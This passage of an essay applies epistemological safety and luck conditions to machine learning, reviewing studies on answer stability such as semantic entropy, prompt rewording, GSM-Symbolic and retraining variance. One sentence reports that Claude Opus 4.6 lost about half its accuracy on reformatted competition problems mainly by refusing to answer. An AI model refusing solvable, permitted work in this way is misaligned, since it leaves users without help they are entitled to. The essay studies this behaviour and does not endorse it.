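A narrower type seems to solve this case, because guessing is unreliable and one could count it as a separate process. But someone would have to know which answers the system guessed, and guesses usually look the same as other answers. Narrowing the type would not help with a second sort of luck, in which a reliable process succeeds in an unusual way. For example, a program might read dates from scanned records and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. On one page, a clerk has written 1873 instead of the correct year, 1878. A smudge makes the program read the 3 as an 8, so it reports 1878. The program is still reliable, however one would ordinarily classify what it did, but its report is true only because one error happened to cancel the other. If the page had been clean, the program would have read it correctly and reported the wrong year.

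## Safety: whether a correct answer could easily have been wrong

The program that misread a smudged 1873 as 1878, and so reported the right year, was reliable but right by luck. Many epistemologists have concluded that reliability is not enough for knowledge, and they add the condition that the particular belief could not easily have been false. To make this precise, they rank the other ways things could have gone by how closely they resemble what actually happened.

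### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed an early condition of this kind, the sensitivity condition, in 1981. A person knows a proposition by a certain method only if, had the proposition been false, they would not have believed it by that method. In symbols,

¬P □→ ¬B(P)

where ¬ means "not", B(P) means that the person believes P by the method in question, and □→ means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". To apply the condition, one finds the nearest case in which P is false and checks whether the person still believes P there. The man with the stopped clock fails, because he would have believed the same thing if he had looked five minutes later. A language model that learned a bridge's opening year from an accurate encyclopedia probably passes. If the bridge had opened a year later, the encyclopedia would have given that year and the model would have learned it.

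Under Nozick's sensitivity condition, people can fail to know what obviously follows from things they know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes. For example, someone who looks at their hands knows that they have hands, and it follows that they are not a handless brain in a vat, receiving artificial experiences. But if they were such a brain, they would still believe that they weren't, so by Nozick's condition they don't know that they aren't one. Nozick accepted this consequence. Sensitivity also cannot be a condition on mathematical knowledge, because there is no possible case in which a mathematical truth is false.

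### Three versions of safety

The safety condition turns Nozick's conditional around. In the version that Ernest Sosa published in 1999, a person knows P only if

B(P) □→ P

or, in words, if the person were to believe P by that method, P would be true. This is a different condition, because reversing a counterfactual can change whether it is true. In David Lewis's example, "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone" is true. But "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false, because Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed away.

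A belief can therefore be sensitive or safe without being both. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, Mary reads an unreliable thermometer that happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because, in the nearest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. It is unsafe because, in another nearby case, she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief. The belief that one is not a brain in a vat is insensitive, but it is safe as long as there is no nearby case in which one is a brain in a vat.

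Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard state the condition differently. In the table, N stands for all the nearby cases and N₁ for the nearest of them.

| Version | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sosa | P is true in every nearby case in which the person believes P by the same method | In all of N: B(P) → P |
| Williamson | In every nearby case, any similar proposition P* that the person believes on a similar basis is true | In all of N: B*(P*) → P* |
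| Pritchard | P is true in all the nearest cases, and nearly all the other nearby cases, in which the person believes P in the same way | In all of N₁ and nearly all of N: B(P) → P |

Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any nearby case, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones because, he argues, luck comes in degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. Williamson appeals to the ordinary meaning of "safe". Anyone who was shot was not safe from being shot, even if the risk was tiny. And a person who is safe from each possible attacker is safe from all of them together, which would not follow if safety allowed small risks, since many small risks can add up to a large one. On his view, safety therefore means no risk.

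A case adapted from Sosa illustrates why Pritchard needs both parts of his condition. A woman drops a rubbish bag down a damaged chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She is right, but only because she drops it exactly as she usually does. If she had dropped it almost any other way, it would have snagged. Her belief is true in the very nearest cases but false in most of the others, and she doesn't seem to know that the bag will arrive. An image classifier is in much the same position if it is right about one photograph but would have been wrong had the photographer stood almost anywhere else.

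None of the three philosophers gives an independent rule for which cases are nearby. Williamson denies that there could be one, because he thinks judging whether two cases are relevantly similar already involves judging whether the person knows. His condition describes the structure of knowledge, and he warns against using it as a test. This makes it less useful for working out, from facts about a learned system, whether its answers can provide knowledge.

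### Facts that could not easily have been different

Sosa's version of safety has trouble with mathematics. Pritchard describes Mathema, who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and comes to believe the correct answer, 156. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random, so Mathema is clearly right by luck. But his belief is trivially safe, because 12 × 13 = 156 is true in every possible case, including every nearby case in which he believes it.

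A birth date raises the same problem, although it isn't a necessary truth. Suppose a language model correctly guesses that an obscure poet was born on 12 March. The trouble with the guess is that the model could just as easily have output 13 March, yet the poet's birth date is the same in every nearby case that differs only in what happens when someone asks. One could reply that nearby cases may also differ in their past, as safety theorists generally allow, and that the poet could easily have been born a day later. But then the verdict on the guess depends on how easily the poet could have been born on another day, which has nothing to do with what is wrong with the guess.

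Safety theorists have therefore extended the condition to other propositions the same method might produce. Pritchard's later version requires that any belief formed on the same basis be true in nearby cases. Williamson's version already covers similar propositions and similar bases. Mathema's belief is unsafe by either standard, because he could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 157, and the guessed birth date is unsafe for the same reason.

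Deciding which other propositions count is difficult. If every output of a language model counted, hardly any of its answers would be safe, because it could easily have been wrong about something. Sven Bernecker gives the example of Mia, who asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended and learns that it was a draw. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about exact scores, and this one could easily have told her a wrong score instead. Mia still seems to know that the match was a draw. A safety theorist can reply that only answers to the same question count, or that Mia's basis was the customer's statement that the match was a draw, rather than simply the customer's word. Both replies are reasonable, but they bring back the generality problem, because the theorist still has to say how narrowly to describe a question or a basis.

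Bin Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, argues that no choice of relevant propositions gives the right result in both of two similar cases. In one, from José Zalabardo, Roger's friend Novak works for MI6, the British intelligence service, and is a reliable source about it on every topic but one. Novak falsely believes that MI6 secretly keeps living brains in vats. To hide this, he tells Roger that it does not. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak's lie and mistake cancel out. The belief is still safe, because MI6 could not easily have had such a collection, since the technology does not exist, and everything else Roger might have learned from Novak about MI6 is true.

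A defender of safety can point out that, by asking Novak, Roger could easily have come to believe falsely that Novak thinks there are no such brains. Counting that belief makes Roger's original belief unsafe, which is the right result. But counting such beliefs gives the wrong result in a case that Zhao adapts from Jennifer Lackey. Stella is a creationist who teaches, from reliable sources, that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her school requires her to say she believes what she teaches. Her pupils seem to learn this fact from her, although they could easily come to believe, falsely, that she accepts it. The defender must therefore either count beliefs about the speaker's opinion and deny that the pupils know humans evolved, or not count them and accept that Roger's belief is safe.

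One reply is that Novak is trying to deceive Roger, while Stella is not trying to deceive her pupils. Zhao answers that both intend the listener to believe something they themselves think is false, and both leave the listener with a true belief. Another reply is that Roger isn't lucky, since his belief would have been true in every nearby case. That is hard to accept unless one already thinks that luck depends only on nearby cases.

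The smudged record has the same structure as Roger's case. If the clerk's slip and the smudge are both a century old, nearly every nearby reading of the page gives 1878, and the program reads almost all other pages correctly. Its report of 1878 is then about as safe as its other reports, yet it is true only because two errors cancelled out. So even an extended safety condition may not exclude every kind of luck that reliability allows. Stella's case is relevant to language models because it suggests that a system with no beliefs could still pass on knowledge.

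### An answer that is right 999 times in 1,000

The disagreement about nearby cases matters in practice when a model samples its answers randomly. A language model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.999 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.001. Suppose a user asks once and gets "Canberra". Under Sosa's 1999 version, the answer is trivially safe because Canberra is the capital in every nearby case. Under the extended versions, it is safe only if drawing "Sydney" doesn't count as a nearby case or if the version tolerates a few errors.

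A comparison with lotteries suggests that the model could very easily have output "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Most epistemologists hold that a person who believes their ticket has lost, purely because of the odds, does not know that it has lost, even after the draw. But the person does know it after reading the result in a newspaper. Newspapers misprint results more often than any one ticket wins, so the probability of error cannot explain the difference. Pritchard explains it by how much would have to change for the belief to be wrong. The ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint would have to get past several editors. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) applies the same distinction to how institutions manage risk. The model would have output "Sydney" if only a random number had been different. By Pritchard's standard, this error is among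 the nearest possibilities, so "Canberra" is unsafe, even if the chance of error is one in a million.

Sosa later rejected this verdict and required only that similar beliefs be true in most nearby cases. The sampled answer easily meets this standard. He imagines that Apple has a million telephone operators, all perfectly reliable except for one liar, and that a machine connects each caller to an operator at random. A caller who reaches an honest operator seems to learn the answer to their question. Someone who receives a sampled answer is in almost exactly the same position.

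Jaakko Hirvelä objects in *No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* that Apple's caller trusts what a person tells them, whereas the ticket holder relies only on the odds. Hirvelä thinks that if the caller also believed the operator only because of the odds, they would no longer seem to know. That may be right, but it has an odd consequence for language models. A user who simply trusts the model could learn that Canberra is Australia's capital, while a user who believed the answer only because they had seen the figure of 0.999 could not.

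Hirvelä's other objection concerns combining beliefs. If the odds are enough for someone to know that their own ticket has lost, they should be enough for every other losing ticket as well. The person could then deduce which ticket won, and would know the winner, which is absurd. Sampled answers raise a milder version of the problem. Suppose a user collects 5,000 answers to different questions, each with an independent 999 in 1,000 chance of being right, and all of them happen to be true. If the user knows each one, and can know whatever they deduce from things they know, they can know that all 5,000 are true. But the chance beforehand that all would be true was 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

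John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio used this kind of accumulation to argue against the proposal that an error is nearby whenever its probability is high. On that proposal, each answer may be safe while their combination is not. They gave a similar argument about a long chain of deductions with a tiny chance of a slip at every step, much like a language model working through a long problem. Williamson accepts that a person can know the conclusion of such a chain, however improbable it was that every step would succeed, as long as the conclusion is properly derived from safe beliefs. He can accept this because he does not equate nearness with probability, so on his view an event that goes against a strong trend may be far from the actual case.

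Even the contrast with newspapers is open to question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small fault in a typesetting machine seems to require less change than seven lottery balls falling differently. If the nearness of a case depended only on how much would have to change, people could not learn anything from newspapers. Human memory and speech presumably also go wrong at random now and then, so the same applies to them. A standard strict enough to exclude "Canberra" when it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being drawn would probably exclude much of what people learn from one another. That is a good reason to doubt that every possible random draw counts as a nearby case, although it doesn't settle which draws do.

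Removing the randomness from a system does not guarantee that its correct answers are safe. Fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, makes an answer repeatable, but the developer could easily have picked another seed. Greedy decoding removes the dependence on the seed by always choosing the top candidate, but even a fully determined outcome can be unsafe. Williamson's example is a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if the laws of nature determine everything that happens, the ball is not safe from falling, because the conditions at the time could easily have been slightly different.

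How much luck greedy decoding removes depends on how far ahead the top candidate is. At a temperature of 1, a candidate with a probability of 0.999 against a single rival has a score about 6.9 higher (the natural logarithm of 999). A change in the question's wording or the training data would have to shift the gap between the scores by that much to reverse the answer. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is only 0.04, so a trivial change might reverse the answer. Greedy decoding would make both answers equally repeatable, even though the
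second is much easier to reverse. Experiments with reworded questions can help distinguish the two cases.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) uses safety to argue that reliability alone does not make a model trustworthy.

1. To trust an algorithm is to treat its output as sufficient for belief.
2. A person should believe something, and act on it without further inquiry, only if they know it.
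3. So an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are true.
4. Knowledge requires having the right answer for the right reason, and a belief held for the wrong reason could easily have been false.
5. A reliable model may give right answers for the wrong reasons.
6. So a reliable model may not deserve trust.

The second premise is the most controversial. A doctor who treats a patient based on a good but imperfect test may be acting sensibly without knowing the diagnosis. Vandenburgh allows for this by excluding cases in which an output is one consideration among several, so the conclusion applies only to people who rely completely on a model.

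To support the fifth premise, Vandenburgh compares some models to purely statistical evidence. Suppose a court must decide whose bus caused a crash and knows only that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right in about four out of five such crashes, but the evidence has no connection with this one. In a nearby case, the evidence is the same but another company's bus caused the crash. A model can become accurate by using such statistical associations.

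The main example is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained such models using the same approach as several published studies. The 408 images of infected patients came from an online collection drawn from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, whether or not it had anything to do with disease. The models did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain, as did simpler models.

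DeGrave and colleagues then examined which parts of the images the models relied on. Maps of the most influential parts of each image sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body and differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers moved a marker from an infected patient's image to an uninfected patient's, the predicted odds of Covid-19 rose by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Shifting the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. The researchers concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

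Some of these shortcuts would probably also work in a new hospital. Differences in how patients were positioned carried over to the Spanish images, and the networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from elsewhere, which would help if one sex was infected more often. A model could therefore pass a test at another hospital partly for reasons unrelated to the patients' lungs. This supports Vandenburgh's fifth premise better than the drop in performance does, because the drop alone is only a failure of reliability.

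The safety condition explains what is wrong with relying on a marker. Suppose the model correctly labels an infected patient's X-ray because of the marker. In a nearby case, an uninfected patient's X-ray has the same marker, and the model gives it the same label, which is false. The marker experiments come close to showing this, but they measured a rise in the predicted odds, which does not always change the label. They are good evidence that the models used irrelevant features, but weaker evidence that any particular correct diagnosis was unsafe.

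### When an irrelevant feature matters

Vandenburgh shows that the average difference between corresponding pixels, though a natural measure of how much an image has changed, doesn't capture the nearness between situations that safety requires. Checking whether a model's output changes when its input changes slightly by this measure is therefore not a direct test of safety. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the X-ray might be different, although the situation would be nearly the same. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's. The pixel distance between the copy and the original would be zero, although the situations that produced them would be far apart.

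Using an irrelevant feature also doesn't always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh illustrates this with a small model whose task is to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well, and computes

z = x + 0.3xy

The model outputs 1 for x if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When x is 0, z is always 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The model is therefore always right, even though y affects its calculation whenever x is 1 and an explanation of its output might reasonably mention y. Evidence that a model uses the wrong feature is a reason to suspect its answers, but whether they are unsafe depends on whether that feature could have led to a wrong answer.

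Safety also depends on which other cases could easily have occurred. Some bird classifiers identify gulls partly by the water behind them. Vandenburgh regards such an identification as unsafe because the classifier would have given the same label to a warbler in front of the same water. But gulls live near water, and warblers mostly don't. If no warbler could easily have turned up at that spot, the label could not easily have been wrong, and the classifier's use of the water may be no worse than a birdwatcher's use of habitat.

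A model's correct answers can become unsafe when its surroundings change, even if the model does not. Suppose a Covid detector cannot distinguish Covid from SARS, a related disease. Of the patients it labels as having Covid, perhaps one in 10,000 has SARS at an ordinary hospital, and one in ten at a hospital during a SARS outbreak. At the second hospital, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because each of those patients could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh compares this to Goldman's example of the barn façades, in which a driver whose eyesight is as good as ever sees a real barn but could easily have been looking at a fake. Similarly, if enough of the photographs on a social media site were AI-generated fakes, people could no longer know from the site alone that a genuine one was genuine.

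Vandenburgh suggests that a case counts as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. This fits the two-hospital case, but it conflicts with Pritchard's view that a lottery win is a nearby possibility even though it is very improbable. On Vandenburgh's suggestion, the sampled answer "Canberra" is unsafe only if the threshold is below one in 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a model fail. Researchers have changed a classifier's output by altering a single pixel, and have made images of horses that a model labels as dogs. Such fragility doesn't make every output unsafe. Someone could fool zoo visitors by painting mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. According to Vandenburgh, an attack matters only if the model works somewhere that attacks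 are likely. A hospital can keep outsiders away from its images, while a system that looks for automated accounts on social media faces opponents who are constantly trying to fool it. Whether a model's answers are safe therefore depends partly on where it is used.

### Success through competence

Sosa eventually gave competence the central role he had once given safety. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. On Sosa's view, a person knows something only if their belief is apt.

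This explains the case of the smudged record well. The program reads records competently, but its report is true because of the smudge, so aptness excludes luck that safety may miss. The sampled answer can also count as apt. If "Canberra" has a high probability because the model learned from accurate text, a correct draw is correct because of what the model learned, just as an expert archer who misses one shot in 1,000 still hits with the others through skill.

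The fake-barn case is harder for this view. The driver sees a real barn with good eyesight, so his belief seems apt, although many philosophers think he doesn't know. Sosa responded in 2007 that the driver has "animal knowledge", which is simply apt belief, but lacks "reflective knowledge", which also requires a proper grasp of one's own reliability. John Greco replied instead that abilities are relative to environments, and that the driver has no ability to recognise barns in that district. Pritchard objects that a pianist in a room that might flood at any moment exercises the same ability as a pianist anywhere else.

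*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that language models have a kind of animal knowledge but no access to the reasons why it is well founded. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats it as epistemic luck when a model takes a correct action but explains it incorrectly. That conclusion needs more support. A good chess player may find the right move through long experience and then explain it badly, but that does not make the move lucky.

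It can also be unclear what a learned system is competent at. The classifier that relied on snow was good at detecting snow. Suppose it correctly labels a wolf in a region where only wolves live in the snow. We could attribute its success to a local competence at recognising wolves, or to a competence at recognising snow together with a lucky fact about the region. Sosa's theory requires a choice between these descriptions, much as reliabilism requires a choice between types of process.

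### Achievements that could easily have failed

In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon (2025) argues that safety is not necessary for knowledge. One complaint is that the usual case for safety is circular. Philosophers argue for the condition by saying it explains why the driver among the fake barns lacks knowledge, but when asked why he lacks it, they answer that his belief could easily have been false. People also disagree about the example. In a 2014 study by David Colaço and colleagues, older participants were less willing than younger ones to say that people in such situations have knowledge.

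Guindon's main argument is an analogy. Knowledge is an achievement, or at least involves one, and achievements exclude some kinds of luck. A juror who needs tea leaves to tell her what the evidence supports deserves no credit for reaching the right verdict. But an achievement can be genuine even if it could easily have been a failure. Danny runs into a smoke-filled building to rescue her dog. Her elderly neighbours, who hardly ever go out, happen to be away. If they had been at home, she would still have saved the dog instead of them, which would have been wrong. She still deserves credit for what she did. Guindon calls this modal luck, meaning luck about which possible situation turns out to be the actual one.

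Knowledge seems compatible with modal luck as well. In one of Guindon's examples, Efe plans to paint the red walls of her gallery white and light them with red lamps for Fahim's birthday party. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls as they are and the lamps off. Fahim arrives, sees red walls and believes they are red. He seems to know it, although he could easily have been looking at white walls under red light. Similarly, suppose a hospital uses a learned system to scan tumours and schedules an update that would make it report every tumour as benign, but the installation fails overnight. If the old version correctly reports a benign tumour the next morning, the scanner could easily have given the same report falsely, but the patient still seems to learn from it that the tumour is benign.

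Guindon concedes that the analogy is not a proof, since knowledge might differ from other achievements. A defender of safety can also reply that the error involves a different method. Williamson distinguishes methods so finely that drinking from a clean glass and drinking from a secretly poisoned one are different bases for believing that the water is pure. Seeing walls in ordinary light and seeing them under red lamps would then be different methods too, as would using the old and the new version of the scanner. But if methods are distinguished this finely, looking at a barn may also be a different method from looking at a façade, and the driver would then know after all.

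A better reply starts from a difference that Guindon also notices. The façades actually stand along the driver's road, whereas the red lamps in Fahim's case are off. A safety theorist could count only nearby cases that have the same dangers as the actual surroundings. SARS patients who are actually in the hospital would then make a Covid diagnosis unsafe, but an update that was never installed would not make the scanner's report unsafe. This restriction does not settle the case of the sampled answer, because the random draw that could have produced "Sydney" actually took place.

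## Experiments that test whether correct answers are stable

A correct answer is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, which depends on situations that never happened. Researchers can usually only speculate about how a person would have answered in those situations, but they can run a learned system on them. To get something like a measurement of safety, they keep the system's parameters fixed, run it on a set of slight variations chosen to stand for the nearby cases, and count the errors.

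*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 grade-school mathematics problems with variants that have the same answer. In 341 of the variants the characters have new names, and in the other 336 the numbers have a new format, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". A pair is a "flip" if the model solves the original problem but not the variant. If the variant is a nearby case, a flip means the original answer was unsafe under Williamson's strict version of safety.

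Finding no errors is weaker evidence. If a system answers 32 out of 32 variations correctly, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is still about 9 per cent. That limit holds only if the variations are a random sample of the nearby cases, and researchers usually pick ones that are easy to produce.

### Four kinds of variation

Experimenters have mainly used four kinds of variation, and an error under each can reveal a different kind of luck.

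| Variation | What changes | Luck that an error can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | The words, but not the meaning | The user happened to choose a wording that works |
| Drawing the answer again | The random numbers behind the sampling | The right answer happened to come up |
| Changing details of the problem | Names, numbers or facts that make no difference to the method of solution | The problem happened to suit a shortcut |
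| Retraining from another random start | The initial values of the parameters | The developer happened to get a system that is right about this case |

Sampling another answer changes the least, since the question and the system stay the same. Retraining changes the most, because it produces a different network. Someone who distinguishes methods as finely as Williamson does could deny that the two networks use the same method, but a user may still be lucky that training produced this network rather than another. Unlike the other tests, changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the correct answer, so a good system's output should change too.

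### Birth dates in 32 wordings

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) ran an early test of this kind and explicitly interpreted it in terms of epistemic luck. They asked several language models for the birth dates of 128 people chosen from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia. They worded each question in 32 ways, using every combination of five small optional changes, such as writing "day" for "date" or leaving the first letter in lower case. They set the temperature at or near zero, so random sampling explains little of the variation they found.

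The consistency index is the probability that two outputs picked at random are the same. It equals the sum of the squares of each distinct output's share. If 24 of the 32 wordings produce one date and the other eight produce another, the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or 62.5 per cent. If all 32 produce the same date, the index is 100 per cent, even if the date is wrong.

GPT-4 was the most consistent model, with an average index of 70.5 per cent. It was right 54.4 per cent of the time overall, but 90.8 per cent of the time when its answers to all 32 wordings agreed, probably in part because those questions were easier. Averaged over the models, consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page, and a model has presumably read more about famous people. Agreement is still a useful sign that an answer is right, but good training data may produce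 both the agreement and the right answer.

Some models gave the same wrong answer in every wording. Falcon-7B gave the same date in all 32 wordings for 20 people, but was right about only one of them. FLAN-T5 did so for four people and was wrong about all four.

Jacomy and Borra count whatever a model asserts as its belief, and treat consistency as an external justification for it. They argue that an inconsistent model's correct answers are lucky, and that perfect consistency is enough to reasonably rule luck out. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's date of birth for every wording of the prompt, so they conclude that it knows the date.

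Both halves of the argument are too strong. One wrong date among 32 would make a correct answer inconsistent, but by Pritchard's version of safety, a rare error doesn't necessarily make that answer lucky. By Jacomy and Borra's criterion, Falcon-7B knows the one birth date it got right, since it asserted the date consistently and the date is true. But it was just as consistent about 19 other people's birth dates, and got all of them wrong. If those birth dates count as similar propositions, as the extended versions of safety suggest, its one correct answer was unsafe.

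### Semantic entropy

Jacomy and Borra removed as much randomness as they could, while Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is not. A user who gets the correct answer gets it by luck.

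Simply counting different answers would exaggerate the variation, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy therefore measures variation in meaning. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether one answer entails a second and the second entails the first. If both hold, the two answers belong to the same group.
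3. Find the share p of the answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) if they all had different meanings. An entropy computed from exact wordings would be about 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently, even though seven of them have the same meaning.

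Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, including LLaMA 2. They estimated how often it would be lower for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy scored 79 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an entropy that ignores meaning and 50 per cent for guessing.

Grouping the answers requires judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the two in different groups and so treated a stable answer as unstable. Bernecker's example of the football result raises the same problem for safety.

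Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because rounding in the arithmetic and other users' load on the server can still change the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it.

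If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, all successes or all failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. The measure is strict, and an agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task than on a single factual question. But the results mean that a current agent's success on one attempt may depend a good deal on luck.

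### Rewording questions

Researchers often test the effect of rewording by comparing overall accuracy, which can miss most of the instability. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, it may be right about the same 70 both times, or it may get 20 of those wrong in the second wording and 20 others right.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested whether 16 models changed their answers to individual multiple-choice questions when the prompt format varied, for instance when the options were shuffled. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point, but the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions at least once.

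Ganesh and colleagues call a question stable for a model if two randomly chosen prompts yield the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. This is Jacomy and Borra's index with a cut-off. On Med-HALT and a test of common misconceptions, models answered about 25 to 30 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 15 to 20 per cent were both correct and stable. Ganesh and colleagues propose counting an unstable correct answer as randomness, just like an unstable error, because a different prompt could have produced an error. This effectively adds a safety condition to the benchmark. Many of their models were small or old, and low accuracy leaves a lot of room for guessing, so the figures probably overstate the problem for stronger models.

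More recently, Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five paraphrases of every task and divided its accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. The newest models generally did modestly better than older ones, but many models remained sensitive to wording. Because this ratio compares averages, it can stay the same even when individual answers change.

### Changing numbers and adding irrelevant facts

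In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school problems with altered names and numbers. When they also added an irrelevant statement to some problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. Many readers concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant statements, so a language model wrote new ones. The large drop in accuracy appeared again. Another model then checked whether each added statement was irrelevant, and it approved only 117 of 945. One approved statement was that a worker had taken unpaid days off in a month that the question wasn't about. A rejected one gave an item's sale price from the previous month, which a reasonable reader might have used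 in the calculation. On the approved problems, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The experimenters conclude that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which they tested in its August 2024 version. So at least some of the apparent fragility came from the test rather than from a weakness that later models overcame. The sample of approved problems is small. A second checking model approved 36 per cent of the statements instead of 12, but the drops were also indistinguishable from zero under that model's standard.

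Harder tests show large differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes of format to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The changes included spelling words backwards and alternating the words of two problems, and the model was told the rule wherever it needed one. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. For safety, a refusal differs from an error because it leaves the user with no belief that could be false.

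The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a 2026 competition, tested a different kind of stability. Entrants had to predict whether a model's correct answer to an olympiad problem was robust or "spurious". According to *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), an answer is robust if no type of rewrite lowers the model's accuracy on the problem by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if at least one type lowers it by 25 or more.

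Most types of rewrite preserve the answer, but one adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. Among the olympiad problems, this type was decisive in 43 per cent of cases and surface changes in at most 10 per cent, although these estimates come from only seven problems. In a separate test, Ishraq and colleagues added a contradiction to competition problems and gave them to a small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. The model did not point out the contradiction in any of its 274 attempts, and it gave the original answer in 44 per cent of them.

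This is closer to a test of sensitivity than of safety, because it checks whether the model still gives an answer when that answer is no longer correct. A model could fail it and still give safe answers to well-formed problems, if contradictory problems rarely come up. Whether an answer counts as spurious can therefore depend on the choice of variation. Ishraq and colleagues trained methods to predict robustness using an easier collection, where a different type of rewrite decided most labels. These methods did little better than chance on the olympiad problems.

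### Training again from another random start

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how much a diagnosis depends on the random start of training. They trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image. The 50 classifiers in each set-up differed only in the initial values of their last layer. In almost every set-up, the 50 were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, so a developer would have had no good reason to prefer one.

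The networks nevertheless disagreed about individual patients. The share of images on which they were not unanimous ranged from 1.2 per cent in one set-up for blood cells to 50 per cent in one for breast ultrasound. An image counts towards this share if even one of the 50 networks dissented, so the ultrasound figure does not mean that half the diagnoses were down to chance. A patient correctly diagnosed by one of the networks is much luckier if only 26 of the 50 got the diagnosis right than if 49 did.

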